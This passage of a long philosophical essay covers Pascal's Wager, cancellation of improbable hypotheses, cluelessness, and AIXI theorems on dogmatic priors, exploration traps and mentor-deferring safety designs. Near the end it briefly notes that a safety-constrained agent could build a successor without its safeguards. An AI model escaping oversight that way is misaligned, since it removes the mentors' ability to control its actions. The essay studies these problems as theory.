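In a more elaborate reply, Paul Bartha treats the Wager as a series of decisions in which each god's probability changes in proportion to how choiceworthy that god looked in the previous round. He accepts only the probabilities that this process leaves unchanged. Some assignments meet this condition, which partly vindicates Pascal. But an updating agent changes its probabilities only in response to evidence, and the fact that a god would be a good bet is not evidence that he exists.

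### Infinite stakes produce ties

Antony Duff and Hájek argued that the Wager's conclusion does not follow from its premises, although many of its critics, including Mougin and Sober, have granted that it does. Suppose you toss a fair coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. This plan has a one-half chance of leading to an infinite expectation, so its own expectation is infinite, the same as that of wagering for God outright. Going out for a hamburger also has an infinite expectation, because there is some chance that you will end up wagering for God.

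Bradley Monton replied that a person whose coin lands tails has the same reason to toss again. Anyone who keeps tossing will, with probability 1, eventually wager for God. But this reply doesn't work for every randomised plan, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. If you roll a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one, and so on, and wager only when a 1 comes up, the chance that you ever wager is only one half.

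Rival gods who offer infinite rewards don't cancel out, because multiplying an infinite reward by any positive probability gives infinity. Suppose a god who gives infinite bliss to apple eaters has a probability of 0.02, and a god who gives infinite bliss to abstainers has a probability of 0.00001. The apple eaters' god is 2,000 times likelier, but eating and abstaining both have an expected utility of ∞. If each reward were worth a million units of utility instead, the gods would add 20,000 to the expected utility of eating and 10 to that of abstaining, and the agent would eat. If there are infinite punishments as well as infinite rewards, an act's expected utility can become ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

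When strange hypotheses cancel out, ordinary reasons decide the choice, so an agent that likes apples eats them. A tie between two acts with infinite expected utility is much worse, because ordinary reasons can't break it. Adding the finite value of an apple's taste to ∞ still gives ∞.

Bartha's method of comparing infinite utilities by their ratios breaks these ties, and so does using hyperreal numbers. If both gods offer the infinite hyperreal reward ω, eating has the higher expected utility by (0.02 − 0.00001)ω. The hypotheses can cancel again, but only if their probabilities are exactly equal, because any positive real-valued difference between them, multiplied by ω, is larger than every finite good.

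### When the sum is exactly zero

With finite stakes, we can state a sufficient condition for exact cancellation. For each strange hypothesis h, let P(h) be its probability and Δ(h) the utility of act A minus the utility of act B if h is true. The strange hypotheses then contribute

T = Σ P(h)Δ(h)

to the difference between the two acts' expected utilities. T is exactly zero if the sum converges absolutely and we can pair the hypotheses off so that each h has a partner h′ with P(h′) = P(h) and Δ(h′) = −Δ(h).

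To prove this, we can replace every hypothesis in the sum with its partner. This only reorders the terms, so the total is still T. But it also reverses the sign of each term, so the total is −T, and T must be zero. The proof requires absolute convergence, because without it reordering the terms can change the total, as happens in the Pasadena game.

Strange hypotheses cancel out only if each has its own opposing hypothesis. If two gods who reward people for not eating apples each have a probability of 0.001, and only one equally probable and equally generous god rewards apple eaters, one of the first two gods is left unopposed. Hypotheses that cancel for one pair of acts may also fail to cancel for another. A god who rewards eating apples and a god who rewards eating pears may cancel when the choice is between an apple and a pear, but both give the agent a reason to eat one of the fruits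 rather than nothing.

Opposed hypotheses can cancel exactly without such a pairing. For example, one god with a probability of 0.002 and a reward of 500 offsets two opposing gods, each with a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 500. But unless some symmetry explains it, exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence.

A strange hypothesis is also harmless if it gives every available act the same finite payoff. Nicholas Rescher considered a forgiving God who rewards people whether or not they wager for him. If the reward is finite, it adds the same amount to the expected utility of both acts, however probable this God is. The difference between the acts stays the same, so no opposed hypothesis is needed to cancel the reward. If the reward is infinite, every act ties at infinite expected utility. Whether a hypothesis is harmless also depends on which acts are available, so a god who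 rewards prayer but ignores diet has no effect on a choice of fruit but matters a great deal when the agent is deciding whether to pray.

### A difference of one bit

Under the Solomonoff prior, two opposed hypotheses rarely have exactly the same weight. Suppose that "a god rewards X" takes 100 bits to state and "a god punishes X" takes 101. The reward is a gain of 2^110 units of utility, the punishment is a loss of the same size, and ordinary considerations count against doing X by 10 units. If a hypothesis of n bits has a weight of exactly 2^−n, the rewarding god adds 2^110 × 2^−100 = 1,024 units to the expected utility of X, and the punishing god subtracts 2^110 × 2^−101 = 512. The remaining 512 units outweigh the 10 units against X, so the agent does X.

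With weights of exactly 2^−n, two opposed hypotheses of different lengths always leave at least half of the larger contribution uncancelled, because each extra bit halves the weight. The full Solomonoff prior adds up the weights of all the programs that state a hypothesis, so opposed hypotheses can come much closer to balancing. The table shows how close they need to be when the heavier one has a weight of 2^−100 and the ordinary stake is 10.

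| Reward or punishment | Contribution of the heavier hypothesis | Largest difference in weight that leaves the ordinary choice unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 2^100 | 1 unit | any |
| 2^110 | 1,024 units | about 1 per cent |
| 2^120 | about a million units | about 1 part in 100,000 |
| 2^200 | about 10^30 units | about 1 part in 10^29 |

If the stakes have no upper limit, only equality is always enough. The direction of the remainder is also arbitrary. In a language where punishment is the default and reward takes the extra bit, the same agent would go to great lengths to avoid X.

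Bounding utilities can make the remainder negligible. If the scale runs from −1 for the punishment to 1 for the reward, the extra bit leaves a remainder of 2^−101, or about 4 × 10^−31. An ordinary stake of 0.01 is more than 10^28 times as large. But the bound helps only if ordinary stakes take up a reasonable share of the scale. An agent could bring its utilities between −1 and 1 by dividing them all by 2^110. Its ordinary stake would then shrink from 10 to about 8 × 10^−33, and the remainder would still be about fifty times as large.

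When the scale is reasonable, opposed hypotheses can stop controlling the agent's choice even if they balance only roughly. The apple god with a prior of 0.02 made an agent give up apples worth 0.01 on a scale of width 1. Suppose the agent also gives a probability of 0.015 to a god who rewards apple eaters by the same amount. Together, the two gods contribute a net 0.005 in favour of abstaining, while the ordinary hypotheses contribute 0.965 × 0.01 = 0.00965 in favour of apples, so the agent eats them again.

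### What a mugger's speech does to the balance

A mugger's offer can upset a perfect balance between opposed hypotheses. Suppose Bostrom's Pascal initially thinks that a magician who rewards people for handing over their wallets is exactly as likely as one who gives the same reward for keeping them. Then a man offers him happy days in exchange for his wallet. The first kind of magician is at least slightly more likely to make this offer than the second, so by Bayes' rule Pascal must now consider the first kind more likely.

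Suppose the odds move only to 100 to 99. Pascal now gives a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion to the magician who keeps his word and 0.99 in 10 quadrillion to the contrary one. An offer of 1,000 quadrillion days gives 100 expected utils in favour of paying and 99 in favour of refusing. The difference is 1 util, which is what the wallet is worth, so Pascal is indifferent. If the mugger then offers ten times as many days, the difference rises to 10 utils and Pascal hands over his wallet.

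Cancellation protects Pascal against every possible offer only if the mugger's speech is no evidence at all, or is evidence for the contrary magician. It could be evidence for the contrary magician if, for example, magicians admire people who stand up to muggers. What remained after cancellation would then favour refusing, and Pascal would keep his wallet to win the magicians' approval, whatever the money was worth to him.

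### Simple and complex cluelessness

Moral philosophers face a similar question about ordinary acts. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves considers someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. Stopping changes the timing of their journeys home, which slightly delays other people and so changes which children those people conceive. The effects of those children's lives continue for millennia and will almost certainly be much larger than the benefit to the old lady.

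These effects do not actually cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk in which each step is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps it is about 80, so most of the steps cancel, but the remainder is still far larger than any single step. So nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking past.

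For any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is a precise counterpart in which walking past does. Greaves argues that we should give both stories the same credence, and that unforeseeable effects like these therefore contribute exactly nothing to the difference in expected value. She calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it poses no problem.

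James Lenman had already objected that such reasoning needs a Principle of Indifference, which requires equal credence in possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If all you know is that someone will take a single-coloured book from a shelf, the principle gives red a probability of 1/2 when the options are red and not red, but 1/n when they are the n possible colours.

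Greaves replies that this shows only that we need a restricted principle. Hardly anyone objects to giving heads a probability of one half when a coin might be biased in either direction, and the statistics of medical trials often start from "flat" priors that rest on the same kind of reasoning. She admits that nobody knows how to formulate the restriction, but she thinks the dictator stories are a clear case for indifference because they match so precisely. This seems right, since exchanging the two acts turns one story into the other, whereas the bookshelf gives us no reason to divide up the colours in one way rather than another. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes.

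In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, both directly and by changing how many children parents choose to have. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that more would be better. Outside funding might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These considerations are too different in kind to mirror one another, and Greaves finds no plausible principle that would require equal credence in both sides of a dispute just because it is unresolved.

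Most strange hypotheses fall outside simple cluelessness too. When discussing expected value, Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if our choice changes its probability in a definite way, even if the effect is extremely unlikely whatever we do. The mugger's reward is such an effect, and so is any divine reward that is even slightly more likely to follow one act than the other because a tradition supports that hypothesis or because it has a shorter description.

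### Imprecise probabilities

An orthodox Bayesian can say that complex cases are merely difficult, and that the agent should still settle on some probabilities and maximise expected utility. An agent with a Solomonoff prior already has these probabilities, but they depend on its programming language, so the choice of language can determine which god the agent favours. Some philosophers think an agent in this position should not commit to a single probability function. They describe its beliefs with a set of probability functions, called a representor.

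For the two gods who reward and punish X, suppose the representor contains two functions, one for each language. In one, describing the rewarding god takes 100 bits and describing the punishing god takes 101, so doing X has 512 − 10 = 502 units more expected utility than not doing it. In the other, the lengths are swapped and doing X has 522 units less. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, defends the maximality rule for such cases as at least as plausible as its rivals. Under this rule, an agent should prefer one act to another only if every function in its representor gives that act the higher expected utility. The agent in this example therefore has no preference and may either do X or not.

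Although the strange hypotheses favour neither act here, they prevent ordinary reasons from settling the choice, so this differs from indifference. If the gods cancelled exactly, the ordinary stake of 10 would settle it. Here, even a stake of 100 would not, because X would still be 412 units ahead on one function and 612 behind on the other.

Mogensen reaches a similar result about charities. Estimates from 2018 put the cost of saving a young child's life through the Against Malaria Foundation at around $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children, spends about $7,500 on each wish. The bednets look far better if we ignore the distant future. But Bostrom has calculated that, if we give even 1 per cent credence to very large estimates of the future population, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth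 far more than a billion lives, and nobody knows whether either donation raises or lowers that risk. Mogensen concludes that an agent that follows the maximality rule and cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the bednets. He admits that he can't prove that a rational agent's probabilities must cover such a wide range, and he relies on the intuition that our evidence is too weak to justify a narrower one.

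The maximality rule also has odd consequences. Mogensen discusses an example from Adam Elga in which an agent is offered two bets in quick succession. One wins $15 if some proposition is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse, so accepting both guarantees $5. If the agent's probabilities for the proposition range from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet has a positive expected value under some of them and a negative one under others. The rule then lets the agent decline both bets and forgo the guaranteed $5. Mogensen considers a rule that ranks acts by their lowest expected utility in the representor. This avoids the problem, but he finds it far too pessimistic as a requirement of rationality.

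*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that no sharp line separates the probability functions that belong in a representor from those that don't. This is a serious difficulty for the maximality rule, because a single function can block a preference. If an act has higher expected utility than the alternative under 999 functions and lower under one extreme function, the verdict depends on whether we happened to include the extreme one.

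Imprecision also gives only limited protection against a mugger. Suppose his speech slightly raises the probability that he will keep his word on every function in the representor, and the increase doesn't become vanishingly small across the set. Then for a large enough offer, paying has higher expected utility on every function, and the maximality rule requires it. If refusing has higher expected utility on some function however large the offer, the rule permits both refusing and paying.

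### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

So far we have assumed that the agent can list the opposed hypotheses. An ideal agent with a Solomonoff prior includes every computable one, but real agents consider only a few. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that ordinary expected value is ill-suited to a decision-maker who can't conceive of many of the relevant futures. He proposes an "unawareness-inclusive" expected value, which is a range of numbers because there are many reasonable ways to account for those futures.

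DiGiovanni (2026) concludes from this, in *Cluelessness*, a post that summarises his case, that impartial concern for all the consequences of our acts gives us no justification for preferring any act to any other, because our grasp of those consequences is too coarse. He allows that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

DiGiovanni attributes to William MacAskill and Nate Soares the reply that if we don't know whether the unknown consequences are good or bad on balance, we should treat them as cancelling in expectation. He answers that this ignorance doesn't make the positive and negative possibilities precisely symmetric. He adds that discovering a new consideration should change our beliefs about the ones that are still unknown, which breaks the symmetry.

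This last point is weaker than it seems, because unknown considerations could balance now even though each discovery will upset the balance. A Bayesian's present expectation is the average of the expectations it might have after learning more. For example, an agent can assign a probability of one half to a coin having landed heads while knowing that looking at the coin will change this probability to 0 or 1.

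He argues more convincingly that the discoveries we have already made are a biased sample. People are more likely to notice hypotheses that they find interesting, for example, and nobody knows which way this bias tilts the result. We have then seen part of the evidence without knowing how it was selected, which is much closer to complex cluelessness than to the simple cluelessness of someone who hasn't looked at the coin. *Should you go with your best guess* makes a similar distinction. We may have no reason to think that an intervention is good, bad or precisely neutral for the far future in expectation.

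The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, in August 2026, was devoted to replies to this argument. *A note against the maximality rule*, an entry in the week's essay competition, argues against the decision rule that leads from imprecision to indecision. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* accepts that questions about the long term are difficult but denies that this means nobody could form a reasonable expectation about them, however carefully they investigated. Greaves had raised a related worry in 2016, observing that choosing a degree course or giving up caffeine can also involve competing reasons with no obvious way to weigh them, yet hardly anyone feels paralysed by that.

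A reader of DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* objected that its conclusion should make no practical difference. The reader argued that we might as well do what we were going to do anyway, because that is what we should do if we aren't clueless, and if we are, we can't tell what to do. This is sensible advice for someone who has to act, but it gives no reason to think that the unknown effects sum to zero.

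### Is it ever right to assume exactly zero?

A strange hypothesis drops out of the comparison between acts when it gives every available act the same finite payoff. Opposed hypotheses also cancel when a real symmetry connects the two acts, although an agent can lose such a symmetry very easily. Suppose an agent has two buttons, left and right, and we take any programming language and add one bit to the front of every program. If the bit is 0, the program runs as before, and if it is 1, the program runs with the two buttons exchanged. Every hypothesis then has the same weight as its mirror image, so with bounded utilities, hypotheses in which a god rewards pressing left cancel those in which a god rewards pressing right.

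When a prior treats two buttons symmetrically, the strange hypotheses about them cancel, but so do the ordinary ones, and the agent has no reason to choose one button over the other. Suppose it then learns that the left button delivers apples. This rules out "right delivers apples and a god rewards right", which was the mirror image of "left delivers apples and a god rewards left". The remaining rival is "left delivers apples and a god rewards right", and the symmetry of the prior doesn't guarantee that these two hypotheses have equal weight. The evidence that gives the agent an ordinary reason to press left therefore also removes the guarantee that the god hypotheses cancel.

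In most real choices, then, zero is only an approximation, and whether it is good enough depends on the stakes. Suppose that helping the old lady is worth a billionth as much as preventing a dictator, and that the chance of causing one is about one in a thousand whether we help or not. The dictator then matters more than the old lady only if the two chances differ by more than about one part in a million. A difference smaller than that is plausible for effects that depend on a few seconds' delay in the traffic, but less plausible if one of the acts were a speech in praise of dictators.

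Even when no hypothesis has an exact opposite, much of their influence can cancel if their directions are unrelated. Suppose 10,000 strange hypotheses have equal weights and equal stakes, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose X, independently of the others. As in a random walk, their net effect should be about as large as that of 80 hypotheses that all point the same way. But if the hypotheses have a common source, such as simulators who share an aim, all 10,000 could point the same way.

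## Can an untested hypothesis rule an agent whose utilities are bounded?

If an agent's utilities are bounded, its expected utilities converge, and whatever remains after opposed hypotheses cancel is often too small to matter. But an untested hypothesis can still control the agent's choices, because a bound limits only the stakes. The prior can give a strange hypothesis a large weight, and the agent may never make the observation that would test it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this to show that an ideal agent with a broad prior can follow almost any policy, however foolish.

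### AIXI

Their agent is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts from a Solomonoff-style mixture of all computable environments. It updates this mixture on what it observes, works out the expected reward of every possible plan, and takes the first action of the best one. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it as a mathematical model of very capable agents.

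AIXI gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, each reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. The value of a policy is the weighted average of the rewards the agent expects from it, so, like the rewards, it lies between 0 and 1. A policy that brings 0.3 at every step has a value of 0.3. The best possible future is a reward of 1 forever (heaven), and the worst is a reward of 0 forever (hell). Under a heaven/hell hypothesis, some act leads to heaven or hell with no earlier sign that it will.

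### The dogmatic prior

For any computable policy π, such as "always press the left button", Leike and Hutter construct a "hell" environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture predicts while the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates from π, all rewards from then on are 0. Their new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. They call it a dogmatic prior because fear of hell makes the agent conform to π as if to an ideology.

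The new prior is still broad because the ordinary mixture gives every computable environment a positive weight, and multiplying these weights by ε/2 leaves them positive. The weights of the hell environment and the ordinary mixture add up to less than 1, so we rescale them to 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε) respectively.

Suppose the agent deviates from π. The hell environment then contributes nothing to its expected reward, and the ordinary mixture contributes at most its weight times 1. Deviating is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If the agent obeys, both parts of the prior predict the same rewards, so obeying is worth at least as much as π is worth on the ordinary mixture. Whenever that value is above ε, obeying is the only optimal choice. (Without the rescaling, deviating is worth at most ε/2 and obeying more than (1 + ε)ε/2, so the comparison comes out the same way.)

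With ε = 0.01, the hell environment has a weight of about 99 per cent. AIXI will then stick to a policy that earns 0.02 per step, even if the ordinary mixture predicts a reward of 1 forever for pressing the other button. In the reversal inequality, the strange hypothesis has a stake of 0.02 and the ordinary hypotheses have a stake of 0.98, but the strange hypothesis is a hundred times as probable.

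### Why the agent never finds out

While the agent obeys, the hell environment and the ordinary mixture give the same probability to everything it observes. As with the apple god, the odds never change, so the hell environment keeps a weight of 1/(1 + ε) however long the agent lives. The agent could get evidence against it only by disobeying.

In an example from an online discussion of the theorem, an agent prints "I am stupid" at every step because its prior gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which printing anything else leads to hell. If the real world gives this agent no reward for long enough, it will come to expect less than ε from its usual message and try another. But if ε is tiny, withholding reward for that long may be impossible in practice, because a stray cosmic ray could occasionally flip a bit and deliver a reward.

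Leike and Hutter also prove that a small enough ε keeps the agent following π for any number of steps we choose, whatever the world does. The ordinary mixture never gives π a value of exactly 0, and there are only finitely many histories of a given length, so we can set ε below the lowest value π has in any of them. Discounting makes the steps after that nearly worthless, so AIXI's value at the start can be made as close as we like to π's in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy is uniquely optimal under some broad prior.

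### Why the same prior barely harms a predictor

A dogmatic prior amounts to an unusual choice of programming language, or universal machine. This choice matters little for prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, the number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's description length, and changing the machine changes that length by at most a constant.

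Imagine a bystander who has the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 and watches someone else press buttons. The bystander is 99 per cent sure that hell will follow the first departure from π. When that person presses the wrong button and still gets a reward, the probability of the hell environment drops to zero. The bystander has lost about 6.7 bits, measured by the log loss in the theorems on mixtures, and from then on predicts as well as anyone with the ordinary prior. AIXI, with the same beliefs, never presses the wrong button, so it never sees the evidence that would rule out hell.

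| ε | Weight of the hell environment | Value of π that keeps AIXI obedient | Most the prior can cost a predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91 per cent | above 0.1 | 3.5 bits |
| 0.01 | 99 per cent | above 0.01 | 6.7 bits |
| 0.000001 | 99.9999 per cent | above one in a million | 19.9 bits |

A predictor learns the right answer after every guess, even a wrong one, but an agent learns only what follows from the act it chose. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but in general it doesn't learn what rewards other policies would have brought.

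This can make AIXI fail even at a prediction task. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. With a prior that is dogmatic about π, AIXI earns an average of 1/3 per bit, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. It may know what the next bit is and still guess wrong, because it expects hell if it departs from π. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at this task if it cares only about the next reward. When π is almost certain to be wrong, such an agent has almost nothing to lose by deviating, and its first reward for doing so shows that there is no hell.

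### Indifference and Pareto optimality

A different universal machine can make AIXI indifferent between all its options. Suppose the agent lives for m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter's machine reads the first m bits of each program as instructions, one for each step. A 1 swaps the agent's action for the other one, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. The machine then runs the rest of the program as an ordinary machine would.

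Under the resulting prior, each bit of the list is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the environment is equally likely to receive either action whatever the agent does. The agent's choices therefore do not affect the probabilities of its observations during its lifetime. Every policy is optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Under this indifference prior, all the agent's hypotheses about the effects of its actions, including ordinary ones, cancel exactly.

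The indifference prior is easier to dismiss than the dogmatic one. No program for its machine is shorter than m bits, and the machine has to match the agent's lifetime. If we lengthen the agent's life without changing the machine, the theorem no longer applies. The prior would also be bad for prediction, because the bound on a predictor's mistakes would be of little use until it had seen about m bits.

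Before 2015, one of the main arguments for AIXI was Hutter's 2002 proof that it is Pareto optimal for any universal prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all the computable ones, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

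Their proof again uses heaven and hell. Suppose policy B beats policy A in this sense. The two must then act differently after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what A does next and 0 forever otherwise. B does worse than A there, which contradicts the assumption. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including one that never does anything. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) still lists Pareto optimality as a property of AIXI, which is correct but gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other agent.

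AIXI also has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. This result depends on scoring AIXI with its own prior. For any ε, Leike and Hutter construct another universal prior under which the same AIXI scores at most ε, while the best policies score at least 1 − ε. This prior gives nearly all its weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states AIXI's optimality more carefully. No other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, but AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. An AIXI that always prints "I am stupid" is also optimal in this sense.

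### Would anyone use such a machine?

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines by how short a program each needs to simulate the others. He looked for a stationary distribution over the machines, but none exists.

We could instead accept only machines that can simulate a chosen reference machine, and be simulated by it, using short programs, but we would then have to justify the choice of reference machine. The dogmatic machine also does rather well on this test. With ε = 0.01, it needs at most seven extra bits to simulate the ordinary machine. To simulate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary machine needs a program containing descriptions of itself, π and ε, plus a constant number of bits. This program can be short if π is simple.

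The reply still has merit, because in an ordinary language the clause "and hell follows any departure from π" takes extra code. Suppose the clause adds 20 bits, which makes its odds about one in a million, and that on the ordinary hypotheses obeying is worth 0.5 and deviating 0.6. The hell hypothesis then adds about 0.0000005 to the case for obeying, while the ordinary hypotheses favour deviating by 0.1. With a prior based on an everyday programming language, the hell hypothesis probably wouldn't control the choice in a case like this, though no theorem guarantees it.

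The case is weaker when the agent is deciding whether to explore, because the expected benefit of one more experiment is often tiny. Heaven and hell hypotheses about the experiment may also fail to cancel, even if they have the same weight, because with bounded utilities the possible gain and loss depend on how well the agent already expects to do. An agent that expects 0.99 per step would lose 0.99 if hell followed and gain only 0.01 if heaven did, so together the two hypotheses count against the experiment. They would count in favour of it for an agent that expects only 0.01.

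An agent can also stop exploring without a hypothesis that exploring leads to hell. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which a safe action always yields a reward of 1/2, while a risky one yields 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action always yielding 0, and it spreads the other half over the possible steps at which the reward becomes 1, favouring early ones. Its discount factor is 0.9.

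At the start, trying the risky action is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 102/103 certain that the risky action will never yield anything. Trying again would almost certainly reduce the value it gets by about 0.05, while the remaining chance of success is worth at most about 0.005, so the agent never tries again. If the risky action begins to yield something at step 200, the agent will keep getting 1/2 when it could have had 1.

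This agent gave the true environment a positive prior probability, yet it never learned to act well in it. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) wrongly describes the theory of AIXI as showing that AIXI eventually behaves optimally whenever the true environment has a nonzero prior probability. The dogmatic prior is a counterexample, because it also gives every computable environment a nonzero probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) correctly cites the dogmatic prior as a notable case in which AIXI fails to converge to optimal behaviour.

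### Can we teach the agent better?

If the agent won't test the hell hypothesis, its designers could do so for it. They could override its controls for a while and make it take actions it would never have chosen. Against the dogmatic prior, a single lesson is enough. The designers make the agent print something other than "I am stupid", it receives a reward, and the hell environment is refuted. (This relies on the agent learning from what it sees, so it would not help an updateless one.)

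But the lessons fail under a slightly different prior, in which the strange environment behaves like the ordinary mixture for the first million steps, whatever the agent does, and punishes departures from π only after that. Specifying "a million" takes very little code, and the proof works as before once the lessons are over. If the designers teach for two million steps, there is another prior in which the punishment starts at three million.

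Some hypotheses would also be too dangerous for a teacher to test. For example, an agent's prior might give a large weight to the hypothesis that the world is just as it seems, except that wonderful things will happen if somebody blows up the Sun.

Defenders of a teaching phase can answer that agents with all but the most perverse priors would agree after enough varied lessons. This is plausible, but designers still have to decide how many lessons are enough, and that depends on the prior. An agent with a good prior explores sensibly without being forced to, while no fixed course of lessons is certain to work if the prior is bad enough. Teaching is most useful for priors in between, and designers would need some way of knowing that theirs was one of them.

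### Exploration and real traps

Designers could instead make the agent explore for itself more than it would by maximising expected utility. One method is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. The agent picks one environment at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts as if it were certainly in that environment. It acts this way for long enough to cover most of the rewards it cares about, then picks again.

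*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero, whichever environment in the class is the true one. The prior affects how long this takes but can't prevent it. With the dogmatic prior and ε = 0.01, each draw has about a 1 per cent chance of picking an ordinary environment. After about a hundred draws, the agent will probably have acted on one of these, departed from π and found that there was no hell.

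The extra exploration can lose a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues describe a class of slot machines in which one arm always pays slightly less than 1, one unknown arm pays exactly 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose the unknown arm could be any of 100 and the reliable arm pays 0.99. An agent that maximises expected utility pulls the reliable arm every time, so over 100 pulls it earns 1 less than it would have by always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms on average before it finds the best one, so it earns about 50 less.

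The method is also dangerous if some of the traps are real. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy available from its current position. Every policy is equally bad in an inescapable trap, so an agent that has fallen into one counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues say their result should be taken "with a grain of salt" for this reason, and add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure.

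A stricter standard is regret, the total reward an agent forgoes compared with following the best policy for its environment. Thompson sampling's average regret per step falls to zero if the environment is recoverable, which roughly means that an agent can make up for any mistake by switching to the best policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that without this condition, no agent can guarantee that its average regret falls to zero in every environment, because a single early mistake may be permanent.

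Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that is certain to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. They assume that in the real world there is no way to keep getting near-maximal rewards forever. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event then either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes too incapacitated to do so.

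The proof depends on heaven hypotheses. Suppose the agent survives 20 jumps off a cliff and then stops. There is a computable environment identical to the real one except that the twenty-first jump leads to heaven. To be sure of doing well in that environment, the agent has to jump again, and the same argument applies after every later jump. If each jump has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving 500 of them is less than 1 per cent.

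An agent that explores enough to escape every false hell must therefore act on every false heaven. As a child, one of the three wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out. He says he wasn't crazy enough to test it. He and his colleagues think this makes it look reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

Another solution is to assume that there are no real traps. Leike and Hutter mention a broad class of environments in which agents can always get back to where they were. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as it ages, maximising expected utility leads to optimal behaviour in these environments. But an agent that considers only these environments no longer has a broad prior, because it gives hell zero probability.

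### Letting a mentor go first

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor who might be human. The more Mentee expects to learn from an exploratory period, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it does at least as well as its mentor and almost never defers. It learns about untested acts only when the mentor performs them, so its safety depends on the mentor's judgement.

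In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) deliberately use hell hypotheses. Their agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a run of ordinary rewards, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor. It also lets mentors explore at random times, less and less often.

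The design works because a Solomonoff-style prior always gives some probability to hell following a new event. Suppose a program of k bits can recognise the event. Then, when the event first occurs, the hypothesis that hell follows has a probability of at least 2 to the power −(k + c), where c is a constant that depends on the machine. If k + c is 30, this bound is about one in a billion, and an L of about two billion is enough to make the agent hand over control.

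This answers part of the complaint about unnatural machines. Only the constant c depends on the machine, so with a large enough L, a hell hypothesis can control the agent's choice under any universal machine. The utilities are still bounded, but their range is now far larger than the rewards the agent actually receives.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough for a given simple event, the agent never causes that event before a mentor has. The agent's caution fades as the event recurs without disaster. If L is about a thousand times the minimum in their theorem, the agent can't cause the event on its own initiative until it has happened nearly 40 times. They also prove that the agent learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, while deferring to mentors less and less often.

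They acknowledge that the agent is not computable, that it could build a successor without the handcuffs, and that it can't tell good new events from bad ones. The agent may also never attempt something beyond all its mentors, even if it would be safe and valuable.

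## Is an agent that never updates more exposed?

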